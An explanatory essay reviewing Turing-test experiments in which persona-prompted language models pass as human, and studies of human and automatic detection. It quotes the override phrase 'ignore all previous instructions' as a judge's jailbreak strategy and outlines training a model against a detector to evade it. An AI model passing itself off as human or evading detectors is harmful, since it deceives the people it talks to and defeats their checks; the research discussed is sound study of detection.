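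Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. By that rule, both models passed with Prolific participants even without the persona prompt, but those results come from only 76 and 70 games, and GPT-4.5's true win rate in this group could be anywhere from 32% to 53%. An equivalence test would have prevented a pass on so little evidence. GPT-4.5's pass with the persona prompt doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

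### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A machine has few chances to make a mistake in four questions, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes. Because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, the researchers gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (interval 51–67%), LLaMa 56% (48–63%) and ELIZA 17% (11–26%).

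Two of these machines had already faced Prolific judges in the five-minute games. With fifteen minutes, LLaMa's win rate with the persona prompt fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that the extra time helped judges a little, though not enough to reliably tell the human from LLaMa. The comparison is rough because the experiments took place at different times with different people. Within the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

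### What the judges asked

In 61% of the five-minute games, the judge made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample sum and chess problem do, in only 12%. A game could count in more than one category.

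Judges were most often right when they used the rarest strategies, such as typing nonsense words or other strange messages, or trying a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these strategies helped or whether skillful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face that a model has plenty to imitate.

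This differs from the earlier two-party study, in which judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a quarter of the earlier games were against ELIZA and another quarter were against real people. Still, a question that helps judges identify one generation of machines may be useless with the next.

Judges mostly gave reasons about style. They mentioned the witness's language, such as a typo, in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many just said they could tell. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or a witness's lack of knowledge, but they gave these reasons less often. As one judge put it, "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

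Ignorance is a sign of being human when it is more common among people than among machines. Suppose 70 strangers in 100 can't answer some question about history, while only 10 models in 100 fail to answer it or pretend to. If a witness was equally likely to be a person or a machine beforehand, one who fails to answer is seven times as likely to be the person as the machine. A correct answer is weaker evidence, making the witness three times as likely to be the machine.

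A persona prompt can weaken this cue by telling the model to act as if it doesn't know much. But the model then has to appear ignorant of the same things a person would be, and someone who can't name the capital of Mongolia usually does know what they paid for lunch. Turing may have recognized this in 1950, since the imaginary witness in his paper gets a sum wrong. In UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen says that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, and that he doesn't think this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

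### Earlier tests and the Finnish test

Two-party tests had pointed toward these results. In *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games with a machine.

Jones and Bergen ran their own two-party experiment, with about 100 five-minute games for each kind of witness. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. Other judges, randomly assigned to real people, called them human more often, in 67% of games. In a later replication with students, Jones, Bergen and two colleagues gave the prompt to GPT-4o. Judges called it human in 77% of games and called real people human in 71%.

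Converting these figures with the sensitivity measure d′ gives estimated three-party win rates of roughly 40% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-4o. In its actual three-party games, GPT-4o had no persona prompt and won only 21.6%. The two designs differ in other ways, but one would expect the lack of a persona prompt to produce a gap of about this size.

Two earlier three-party tests ended quite differently, with judges right at least 90% of the time. The larger one, *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. It set no time limit, excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games with a machine, and included Turing's man–woman game to get the baseline his criterion requires. Judges were wrong in 21 of the 37 games with a male impostor (57%), but in only 1 of the 37 where GPT-4-Turbo played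 against a person (3%), so the machine failed badly by Turing's criterion.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the passes others had reported to the five-minute limit, and note that their own machine games took 14 minutes on average. But persona-prompted models have since performed well in 15-minute games, so time can't explain most of the difference in results. Game length didn't predict accuracy in Temtsin and colleagues' data either, though judges gave only one wrong verdict in the machine games, so the data could hardly have shown an effect.

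The prompt is a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university in New Zealand and to make grammatical errors, but also to "answer in formal language". Formal sentences with grammatical errors don't read like a student's writing, or like most other people's. The result shows that GPT-4-Turbo failed with that prompt, but it gives little evidence of how the model would have done with a better one.

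*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes the smaller test, by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría. Judges chatted over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine games out of ten.

The Finnish test is the most recent. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected models to do worse in Finnish than in English, because they are trained on much less Finnish text and because spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people play a three-party game online against ChatGPT 5.2, which seems to be the newest model that human judges have faced in a published three-party test. Models have also played in looser formats. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), for example, 17 people and 19 language models judged one another, and people sometimes took a model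 for a human.

In the Finnish game, each judge sent a question to both witnesses and saw the two answers at the same time, so response times couldn't reveal which witness was the machine. The model also received the approximate length of the human's answer and matched it. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. It suggested a Finn between 18 and 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone and sometimes forgets details or dodges a question, with instructions to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly validation.

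Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 wrong. The other three counted as undecided because the judge had chosen the lowest confidence level. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed, contrary to the prediction they had registered in advance.

But 36 games are too few to show much. Leaving out the undecided verdicts, judges were right 52% of the time, with an interval of 35% to 67%. This rules out a failure like GPT-4-Turbo's, but judges could still be right 65% of the time. Judges did about that well against GPT-4.5 without its persona prompt, and among students that counted as a failure for the model. If Finnish judges really were right 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three.

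The table compares the three-party tests by how often judges were right, so that low figures are good for the machine.

| Test | Machine | Games | Judges right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 37 | 97% | 86–99% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 33 (decided) | 52% | 35–67% |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 151 | 44% | 37–52% |
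| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | GPT-5 | 150 | 41% | 33–49% |
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | 254 | 27% | 22–33% |

### Has the Turing test been passed?

In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) wrote in The Week that two models had passed and had convinced people that they were human. Accepting this means believing that the judges were competent and made an effort, the machine deserves the credit rather than whoever wrote its prompt, the chats were long enough, and the human witnesses were a fair comparison. People have disputed all of these assumptions.

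Judges in the five-minute games picked ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time, which suggests that some weren't paying attention. Suppose everyone who picked ELIZA was guessing. Guessers pick the machine half the time, so about 47% of the judges would have been guessers. Because guessing pulls every win rate toward 50%, GPT-4.5 would have needed to win about 93% of its games against attentive judges to reach its overall rate of 73%. Carelessness therefore can't explain GPT-4.5's result. It could help explain LLaMa's 45% among students, where the same calculation has attentive judges right 57% of the time.

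Many judges who picked ELIZA reasoned that a modern AI would be helpful and polite, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". One could call these judges gullible in another sense, since they were wrong about what machines are like. But neither knowing more about language models nor using chatbots more often consistently made judges more accurate. These were ordinary people rating their own knowledge, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that experts in AI or psychology might do better. That objection doesn't apply to Turing's version of the test, which called for average judges, but it does limit what we can infer from a pass about how other judges would do.

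Participants in Jones and Bergen's test may have made little effort. According to their 2025 preprint, Prolific participants received $13.75 for about 50 minutes, whether or not their verdicts were right. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects to this payment scheme, the lack of a quiz on the rules, and having people switch between judging and being judged. In the test it proposes, everyone kept one role and took a quiz, and both the judge and the human witness earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. Judges were right in 22 of 31 games against a model with a persona prompt.

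The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as LLaMa-3.1-405B, so this may not be the improvement it sounds like. Even with a bonus, judges failed to spot this tiny model in nine games. The judges in Temtsin and colleagues' study got no bonus and were almost always right, so the lack of a bonus probably didn't decide these results. However, none of these experiments paid judges for accuracy against a strong model with a good persona prompt, so we don't know how many points of GPT-4.5's win rate depend on judges not trying very hard.

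If GPT-4.5 passes only when people give it a prompt describing a persona to adopt, perhaps those people deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instruction. ELIZA ran on a script that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behavior into a model, and that it would be strange if this changed the verdict.

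This is a good answer to the claim that the prompt is cheating, but the system that passed was GPT-4.5 together with a character that researchers had selected by trial and error. The Finnish test weakens the objection more directly, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own character. Bergen had suggested that models may be better at seeming human once told how than at working out how to do it. ChatGPT 5.2 worked it out when asked, and its answer looks a lot like the prompts that researchers had found by experiment. However, the evidence that its character was convincing comes from only 36 games.

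**Short chats.** The fifteen-minute games address the complaint that five minutes is too short, but they don't test anything longer than fifteen minutes. The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but they were also short tests when measured by the amount of conversation. Players answered someone else's questions while asking their own, and judges asked only about five questions on average. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting.

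**Uncoached human witnesses.** Jones and Bergen gave the machine a character chosen for its success in earlier trials, but gave the human witnesses only a page of rules. They concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is the most damaging of the five objections to the 73% figure.

A human witness who knew what judges look for would presumably lose less often. Coaching could also go beyond style and teach the witness to volunteer things that only a fellow student would know, or to help the judge plan questions that a machine would find hard, as the woman in Turing's original game is supposed to do.

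However, the objection doesn't make the result artificial. People who chat with strangers online haven't been coached either, so the experiments compare the machine with people as a judge would normally meet them. The headline is right to the extent that ordinary judges, in chats of up to fifteen minutes, could not tell an ordinary person from a well-prompted model.

### Why judges picked the machine more often than the person

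A win rate of 73% is stranger than one near 50%, because if the test measures how human a witness seems, it is hard to see how a machine could beat an actual human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that a machine can at best equal what it imitates, so any result above 50% is a sign that something went wrong with the experiment.

Jones and Bergen point out that judges can't perceive humanness directly and can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. A witness that fits a judge's idea of how people write and clashes with the judge's idea of how machines write will win, whether it is a person or a machine. By the formula for three-party tests, a 73% win rate means that GPT-4.5 seemed, on average, about 0.86 standard deviations more human than the real participants. If the impressions follow bell curves, a typical GPT-4.5 performance seemed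 more human than about 80% of the human ones.

Real people often don't fit the judge's idea of a person. In the two-party study, one judge was 100% confident that a human witness was an AI because the replies were slow and the witness wouldn't say where they grew up. Another was equally confident that GPT-4 was human, giving the reason "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa," although the delay was built into the program.

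These mistakes are consistent enough that a judge who reversed every verdict in the games with GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time. Judges could detect a difference between the machine and the human, but they usually took it as a sign that the machine was the human. This fits Jones and Bergen's finding in the preprint that judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt tended to be less accurate when they were more confident.

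The same thing happened with a single cue in the Finnish test. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of a judge who asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other as the human, citing a missing comma and the colloquial verb form "mee". Questions about the known weaknesses of language models, by contrast, led to more right answers than wrong ones. The overall result near 50% therefore came partly from good and bad cues canceling out.

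Judges in these experiments weren't told their results, so they couldn't learn to reverse their choices. With feedback, they might have discovered within a few games that the witness who used slang and made typos was usually the machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested language models on 557 pairs of the same conversations. The models did much better than the human judges, and the best one picked the human about 78% of the time. But a rule such as "choose the less charming witness" would stop working once someone rewrote the machine's prompt.

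Whether GPT-4.5 passed therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. It passed easily if the test measures whether people can pick out the human, but failed if the test measures whether the machine is indistinguishable from people. Even a win rate of exactly 50% would not have shown that it was indistinguishable, because a developer could have produced that rate by using the persona prompt in 39% of games and leaving it out of the rest. The machine would then have won more than half of the games with the prompt and fewer than half of those without it, and a judge who knew both styles could have recognized it in either.

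## Whether the difference is gone or people fail to notice it

Judges may be unable to tell a machine from a person because the machine's output no longer contains anything that sets it apart, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of encoding. The difference may also still be there but be overlooked or misread, which they call a failure of readout. No judge could succeed after a failure of encoding, but a failure of readout applies only to the judges who took part, and others might do better with the same text.

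Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was given a persona prompt. Judges who are wrong that consistently must be responding to a real difference and misreading it. A win rate near 50% could mean either that the difference is gone or that the judges fail to notice it. Giving the same text to better judges can help show which. If one of them reliably succeeds, there was a difference to detect, but if they all fail, there may still be one, since nobody can try every possible judge.

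### Answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues tried this with written answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story involves something like a lie, irony or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character thinks or why they acted that way. People and GPT models answered the same eight stories. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges couldn't use wrong answers as a clue. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

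A judge read a story and one pair of answers. Half the judges had to say which answer came from the human, and the other half which came from the machine. The researchers recruited 3,824 human judges online. Each made a single judgment, so none could improve with practice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers, and gave as many verdicts as the people did.

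The table gives the sensitivity d′ in each condition. This d′ measures performance on the whole comparison, not on a single reply, so the formula for three-party tests doesn't apply. The last column gives Φ(d′/2), the probability that a judge with no preference for the first or second answer is right.

| Judge | Author of the machine answers | Task | d′ | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | Find the machine | 1.36 | 75% |
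| People | GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the machine | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the machine | 0.79 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Find the human | −1.11 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the machine | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human | 2.01 | 84% |

These percentages are probably a little low for the better judges. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair and task, from only eight verdicts, and adjusted perfect scores downward because they would make d′ infinite. A judge who was right all eight times would therefore get a d′ of about 2.56, which the formula converts to 90%. Reversing the adjustment implies that GPT-5 was right in roughly 90% of its verdicts.

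People found GPT-5 much harder to detect than GPT-4, and when they had to pick the human answer, they did only slightly better than guessing. If they had been the only judges, GPT-5's answers might have seemed nearly the same as human ones.

But the answers were far from the same. Zhao and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer, including its length, typos, punctuation, vocabulary and repetition. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that weights the difference between the two answers on each feature and adds up the results. It picked out the human answer in about 98% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. By the theorem of Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 92.5% accuracy on such pairs requires a total variation distance of at least 0.6 between the distributions of single human and machine answers, on a scale where 0 means identical and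 1 means no overlap. The best possible judge might do even better than this classifier, because twelve features can't capture everything in a text.

The drop from 98% to 92.5% suggests that GPT-5's answers are closer to human ones than GPT-4's were, though the drop is less certain than the gap between people and the classifier. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 11 percentage points. The GPT-5 pairs also used a new set of human answers, so some of the drop may have come from differences between the two sets of human answers.

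Even without the classifier, the two tasks show that people weren't using all the information in the text. The judges read the same pairs in both tasks, and finding the machine's answer is logically the same problem as finding the human's, since ruling out one answer selects the other. Yet their d′ against GPT-5 was 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in the other. Because the text was the same, the lower score must reflect how people read it.

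### Ignoring a clue and reading it backward

A judge can waste a clue by ignoring it or by taking it as evidence for the wrong side. To separate these mistakes, Zhao and colleagues fitted a second regression that predicted the judges' choices instead of the true source. They now had two lists of weights: e, which shows how each feature really distinguishes human from machine, and r, which shows how the judges used it. They compared the two with the cosine similarity,

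alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

This equals 1 if the judges weighted the features just as the classifier did, 0 if their weights were unrelated to the classifier's, and −1 if their weights were the exact opposite. A second index, overlap, uses the same calculation but ignores the signs of the weights, so it shows whether the judges relied on the informative features, even if they misread what those features indicated.

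Judges were fairly good at telling GPT-4's answers from human ones, with an alignment of 0.78 when they had to find the machine and 0.70 when they had to find the human. GPT-4's answers were longer, contained fewer typos and repeated more of the story, and the judges correctly took length as a sign of the machine.

GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length from human answers, but denser punctuation and, again, fewer typos distinguished them. People still relied heavily on length and made little use of punctuation, and their alignment fell to 0.62 and 0.35. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned how older chatbots wrote and hadn't updated. This would explain why human accuracy fell so much more than the classifier's.

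As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the machine or the human. That choice was usually right when it was looking for the machine and usually wrong when it was looking for the human. Its overlap was high in both tasks, so it was relying on the right feature, but its alignment when looking for the human was −0.76. A judge like this helps the machine pass even though it responds strongly to the feature that distinguishes the machine from the human.

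GPT-5 had an alignment of 0.92 in both tasks. Recognizing its own style may have helped, since no experiment here had GPT-5 judge another model's answers. But familiarity can't be enough, because GPT-4 also judged its own model's writing and did badly.

GPT-5 was less reliable at explaining its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues asked every judge for reasons and compared them with the features that predicted the judge's choices. GPT-5 mostly named features it used, but sometimes gave them the wrong direction. For example, it wrote that greater detail suggested a machine, when it was in fact more likely to judge detailed text human. People's choices were less accurate, but their explanations matched those choices better. Someone learning to spot machine text would therefore do better to study GPT-5's verdicts than its reasons.

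The judges saw only finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions, and explaining why a character lied is closer to schoolwork than to conversation. The models were answering a psychology test, and Zhao and colleagues note that the convergence between GPT-5 and people did not come from any instruction on individual trials to imitate a human.

A persona prompt would target the features that gave GPT-5 away. In the prompt for their five-minute games, Jones and Bergen told the model never to end a message with a period or use an apostrophe for missing letters. Adding a few typos would also be easy. The 92.5% applies to a model without such a prompt, so it doesn't by itself show whether a model with one would still differ from a person.

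### Machine judges of live chats

*Inverse Turing Bench* provides evidence on models posing as humans. It consists of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and a machine judge has to say which of the two witnesses was human. The machine judge only reads the conversations, so it has to rely on answers to questions the human judge chose in the original game.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, had the best score at 89.4%. The best language models were Claude Opus 4.6 with 77.9% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. The human judges who had played these games were right in 54.6% of them. The persona prompt had a large effect that the overall scores don't show.

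| Judge | All pairs | Witness without persona prompt | Witness with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People in the live games | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The two language models caught nearly every undisguised machine, but each model's accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points when a short prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old was used as a disguise. They still did better than guessing, though with about 270 pairs in that condition, their true accuracy could be anywhere from the low fifties to the mid-sixties in percentage terms.

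The persona prompt had no such effect on GPTZero, whose accuracy stayed about the same. *Inverse Turing Bench* explains this by how each kind of judge works. A language model acting as a judge evaluates content, such as whether the answers are coherent and whether the witness behaves like a person. GPTZero is one of a family of detectors that use word probabilities. Text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another, while people more often choose words that no model would have ranked highly. A persona prompt changes what the model writes about and which words are likely, but the model still writes by picking likely words.

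That explanation is plausible, though the benchmark doesn't test it directly. Using word probabilities also doesn't guarantee success. DetectGPT, a free detector based on the same general idea, makes small meaning-preserving changes to a text and measures how much less probable the text becomes. It scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The version in the benchmark used a small language model from 2022 to calculate the probabilities.

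GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. A programmer wrote ELIZA's phrases by hand, so they had little in common with the language-model output that GPTZero detects. Without the ELIZA games, its score rises to about 93%. Nearly all the machines people are likely to meet for now are language models, but GPTZero might miss a system built on different principles.

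The benchmark also includes two small classifiers trained on the transcripts and tested on pairs left out of the training. One counted only how often the witness used each word, and scored 47%. The other, a small language model called DistilBERT that also uses word order and context, scored 78%. So a program could learn the clues from a few hundred labeled examples, but they weren't a handful of giveaway words that a judge could memorize.

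Together, these results show that the machines passed in Jones and Bergen's games because people failed to notice the difference. Most of the games contained the information needed to tell machine from human, even when the witness had a persona prompt and typed only a few words at a time.

There are two reasons not to generalize this result. First, the best judges are newer than the witnesses, which date from 2024 and early 2025 (apart from ELIZA). *Inverse Turing Bench* notes that these judges may have seen text from the witness models in training, and it leaves open whether a new detector would catch an equally new witness. Second, every disguised witness in the set played the same character, an introverted gamer, and a detector that does well against him might do worse against other characters, such as a retired nurse or a bored teenager.

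Longer conversations didn't reliably make any of the judges more accurate. GPTZero's accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% across conversations of different lengths, and Opus 4.6's ranged from 59% to 86%, but neither rose steadily with length. The longest groups contain few games, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length, but it does not suggest that a few more messages would have made these judges certain.

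### Seven chatbots that took machines for people

Press reports in October 2026 seemed to show the opposite. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots acting as judges had identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. One might conclude that if machines can't recognize one another, no difference between machine and human remains.

The study behind the reports is *When machines judge humanness*. Its seven judges were chatbots from late 2024 and early 2025, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In each test, a judge could ask one hidden witness, either a person or a language model, up to ten questions before estimating the probability that the witness was human. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, compares the three successes with all 238 tests, which makes the judges look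 even worse than they were, because only 98 tests had a machine to find. In the other 140, the witnesses were 20 members of the research group, and all seven chatbots questioned each of them.

Half the machine witnesses had a minimal prompt, which told them to hide that they were AI and to write as much like a person as possible. The other half had detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers, make occasional small mistakes and hold back a little. Müller gives detection rates of 6.1% for the minimal prompt and zero for the detailed one, which corresponds to three of 49 tests and none of 49.

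Part of the explanation is that these were two-party tests, in which a judge that always answers "human" never catches a machine. The seven chatbots leaned heavily toward answering "human". On average, they gave the real people a 78% chance of being human and the machines an 88% chance. The paired format of *Inverse Turing Bench* rules out this kind of bias.

Bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because the machines scored higher than the people. If the chatbots had compared a person and a machine side by side, they would probably have picked the machine as the human more than half the time. The same reversal occurred in GPT-4.5's games with human judges and, before that, with older language models. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part in the conversations judged transcripts from earlier Turing tests. They were less accurate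 than the judges who had asked the questions, and worse than chance overall.

The age of the chatbots used as judges probably matters a great deal. On *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-3.5 scored 40% and GPT-4 48%, while Claude Opus 4.1, which came out a few months after most of the seven chatbots, reached about 60%. The benchmark doesn't include any of the seven, but they would probably have scored somewhere in between. They would have done worse against disguised witnesses, since even Opus 4.6 lost most of its advantage against them.

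The judges also asked the wrong questions, most often about emotions (14% of questions) and memories (13%). They most often based their verdicts on how authentic the witness's personality seemed or how believable its feelings were. A language model can produce a believable childhood memory on request, while a researcher answering a chatbot's tenth question may not make the effort. In the three tests where a judge did identify a machine, it was mainly because the answers were conspicuously structured and uniform. These are features of form, like the punctuation in GPT-5's answers and the word probabilities that GPTZero measures.

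The study shows that seven judges that were already old when the newspapers wrote about them failed to detect the difference between machine and human, but it doesn't show that the difference was absent from the transcripts. A detector like GPTZero might have found most of the machines in the same transcripts, but one would have to run it to know.

### Readers who know what to look for

If programs can find the difference, perhaps some people can too, but ordinary readers aren't very good at it. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Language models had written half of the texts. The readers were right about 59% of the time and were slightly more inclined to answer "human". They found factual and highly structured formats easier to judge than more complex genres. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether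 a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance throughout the experiments but never reached 75%.

A few readers do far better. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer published *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. Five people who often used chatbots for writing judged 300 nonfiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong for only one. They did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, and their accuracy held up when the machine text was paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. They looked for words that chatbots overuse and for subtler signs such as formality and a lack of originality.

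The vote accounts for some of this. If five readers make mistakes independently and each is right 93% of the time, the majority is right in about 99.7% of cases, or one mistake in 300. So the individual readers needed to be very good, but not almost infallible. But a vote only helps if judges are right more than half the time. In the games against GPT-4.5, judges were right 27% of the time, and by the same arithmetic a majority of five would be right only about 13% of the time.

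This seems at first to conflict with the live tests, in which Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots often or knowing more about them. One difference is the amount of text. An article runs to hundreds of words, while a witness in a five-minute game sent about four messages, and the persona prompt instructed the model to keep most of its messages under five words. An expert who recognizes machine writing by its overly neat paragraphs can't use that clue in a chat without paragraphs.

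The kind of experience also differs. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day counts as a frequent user but may never look closely at its prose. The expert readers used chatbots for writing, so they had presumably read a lot of machine text critically and often compared it with what they would have written themselves. Jones and Bergen's participants rated only how often they used chatbots and how much they knew about them, and neither rating measures skill at reading machine text.

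Zhao and colleagues' results fall between these two. Against GPT-4, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week did no better than the rest. Against GPT-5 they did better, but only when they had to find the machine's answer. In that task they had stopped relying on length and were using punctuation and typos instead. This suggests that experience helps by keeping readers' idea of machine writing up to date, and helps most when they are asked to find the machine. But the study compared groups, so more observant people could also just use chatbots more.

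If expertise works that way, readers have to keep renewing it. Models from 2024 wrote the articles in the 2025 study, and Zhao and colleagues found that length, a useful clue with GPT-4, had nearly stopped being one with GPT-5. The almost perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the same five readers would do with a model from late 2026. They might have kept up, since they see the new models' writing as soon as anyone does.

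### Whether judges can learn

Judges in the five-minute games had little chance to learn, because each judged only four rounds. DistilBERT found a usable pattern in the same transcripts, but it had hundreds of correct answers to learn from.

Short lessons don't seem to help people spot machine text much. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers couldn't tell GPT-3's text from human text. They gave other readers detailed instructions, annotated examples, or pairs of human and machine text to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement wasn't significant across the three types of text they tested.

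Feedback after every answer works better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), Jiří Milička and colleagues showed about 250 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Half were told after each pair whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved significantly, and so did their sense of when they were likely to be wrong. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, as Jones and Bergen's judges tended to do against GPT-4.5. Many participants had started with false ideas about machine text, such as that it would be stiff.

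The two results are consistent if readers fail mainly because they have the wrong idea of how machines write. A list of tips may replace one stereotype with another, while feedback on repeated mistakes shows readers which of their own clues are unreliable. But a reader trained on one model's default style has learned only that style, which a developer can change in a minute by editing the prompt. None of these studies trained judges on live chats with a machine playing a human character and then tested them on a character they had not met. That experiment would show whether people can learn to detect machines in general or only particular characters.

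### What it means to say that people can no longer tell

On this evidence, the claim that people can no longer tell machine from human holds only for some readers working without help. Ordinary judges can't tell the difference in short chats with a well-prompted model, but the best detectors can in the same chats, and expert readers could with the articles of 2024.

How much this distinction matters depends on the question. Turing asked about an average judge, so a machine can pass his test if the judge misreads the evidence. Fraud can succeed the same way, because a program that could identify a supposed landlord as a language model doesn't help a victim who isn't using it. But people's failure to notice a difference doesn't show that machines now write as people do, and GPTZero's score is good evidence that the models in the benchmark don't.

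A detector also helps less in ordinary use than 89% suggests, because that figure comes from choosing between two witnesses when exactly one is a machine. When GPTZero judged single conversations, it was right 77% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate for people and machines, and that 50 of 1,000 conversations on a website are with a machine. It would flag about 39 of the machines and 215 of the people, so roughly five out of six flagged conversations would be with a person. A stricter threshold would flag fewer people but miss more machines. So a program can measure a reliable difference between human and machine text even when no one can say with confidence whether a particular stranger is human.

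The difference may also shrink. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones than GPT-4's, apparently without anyone having aimed for that, and Zhao and colleagues think it was a by-product of general improvement. A developer who wanted to evade detection could train a model against a detector, rewarding the model whenever the detector classifies its text as human. That would remove the clues this detector uses, and probably some that others use. Finding out whether the text still encoded any difference would take new detectors trained on the new model's output.

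## Longer and stricter tests in text

Many people accept that GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games but deny that it has passed the real Turing test. They mean a test closer to the one Max Newman raised with Turing in 1952, with no questions barred and a capable judge who has plenty of time and tries hard.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that brief exchanges can't reveal whether a machine stays coherent over a long conversation, understands context or reasons abstractly. Traders on the prediction market Manifold raised a similar point about Jones and Bergen's result while betting on *AGI When?*, a question about a "high quality" Turing test lasting at least two hours. One trader bought "yes" shares anyway, taking the five-minute result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Another thought "high quality" meant AI experts as judges, people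 with science doctorates as the human witnesses, and hours of questioning.

### What the extra conditions would change

Extra time may not help the judge much if the exchanges provide overlapping evidence. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour conversation would have about 88 exchanges instead of 11. If the machine differs from people by a d′ of 0.2 in each exchange and the exchanges carry independent evidence, a three-party judge's accuracy rises from 68% to 91%. But if the impressions from any two exchanges have a correlation of 0.1, it rises only from 63% to 66%. The judge gains more from things a short chat has no time for than from more small talk. Examples include returning to an earlier answer, or teaching the witness a made-up card game and playing it an hour later.

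Two hours of chat is not much text for a language model, although critics often expect the machine to lose track of its own story in that time. Someone who types 40 words a minute without a break produces 4,800 words in two hours, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could process up to a million tokens at once. A name that the machine gives its sister in the first minute is still part of its input in the last. A persona can also make lapses believable. In the Finnish test, for example, the prompt described the model as having an imperfect memory and opinions that could shift during the conversation.

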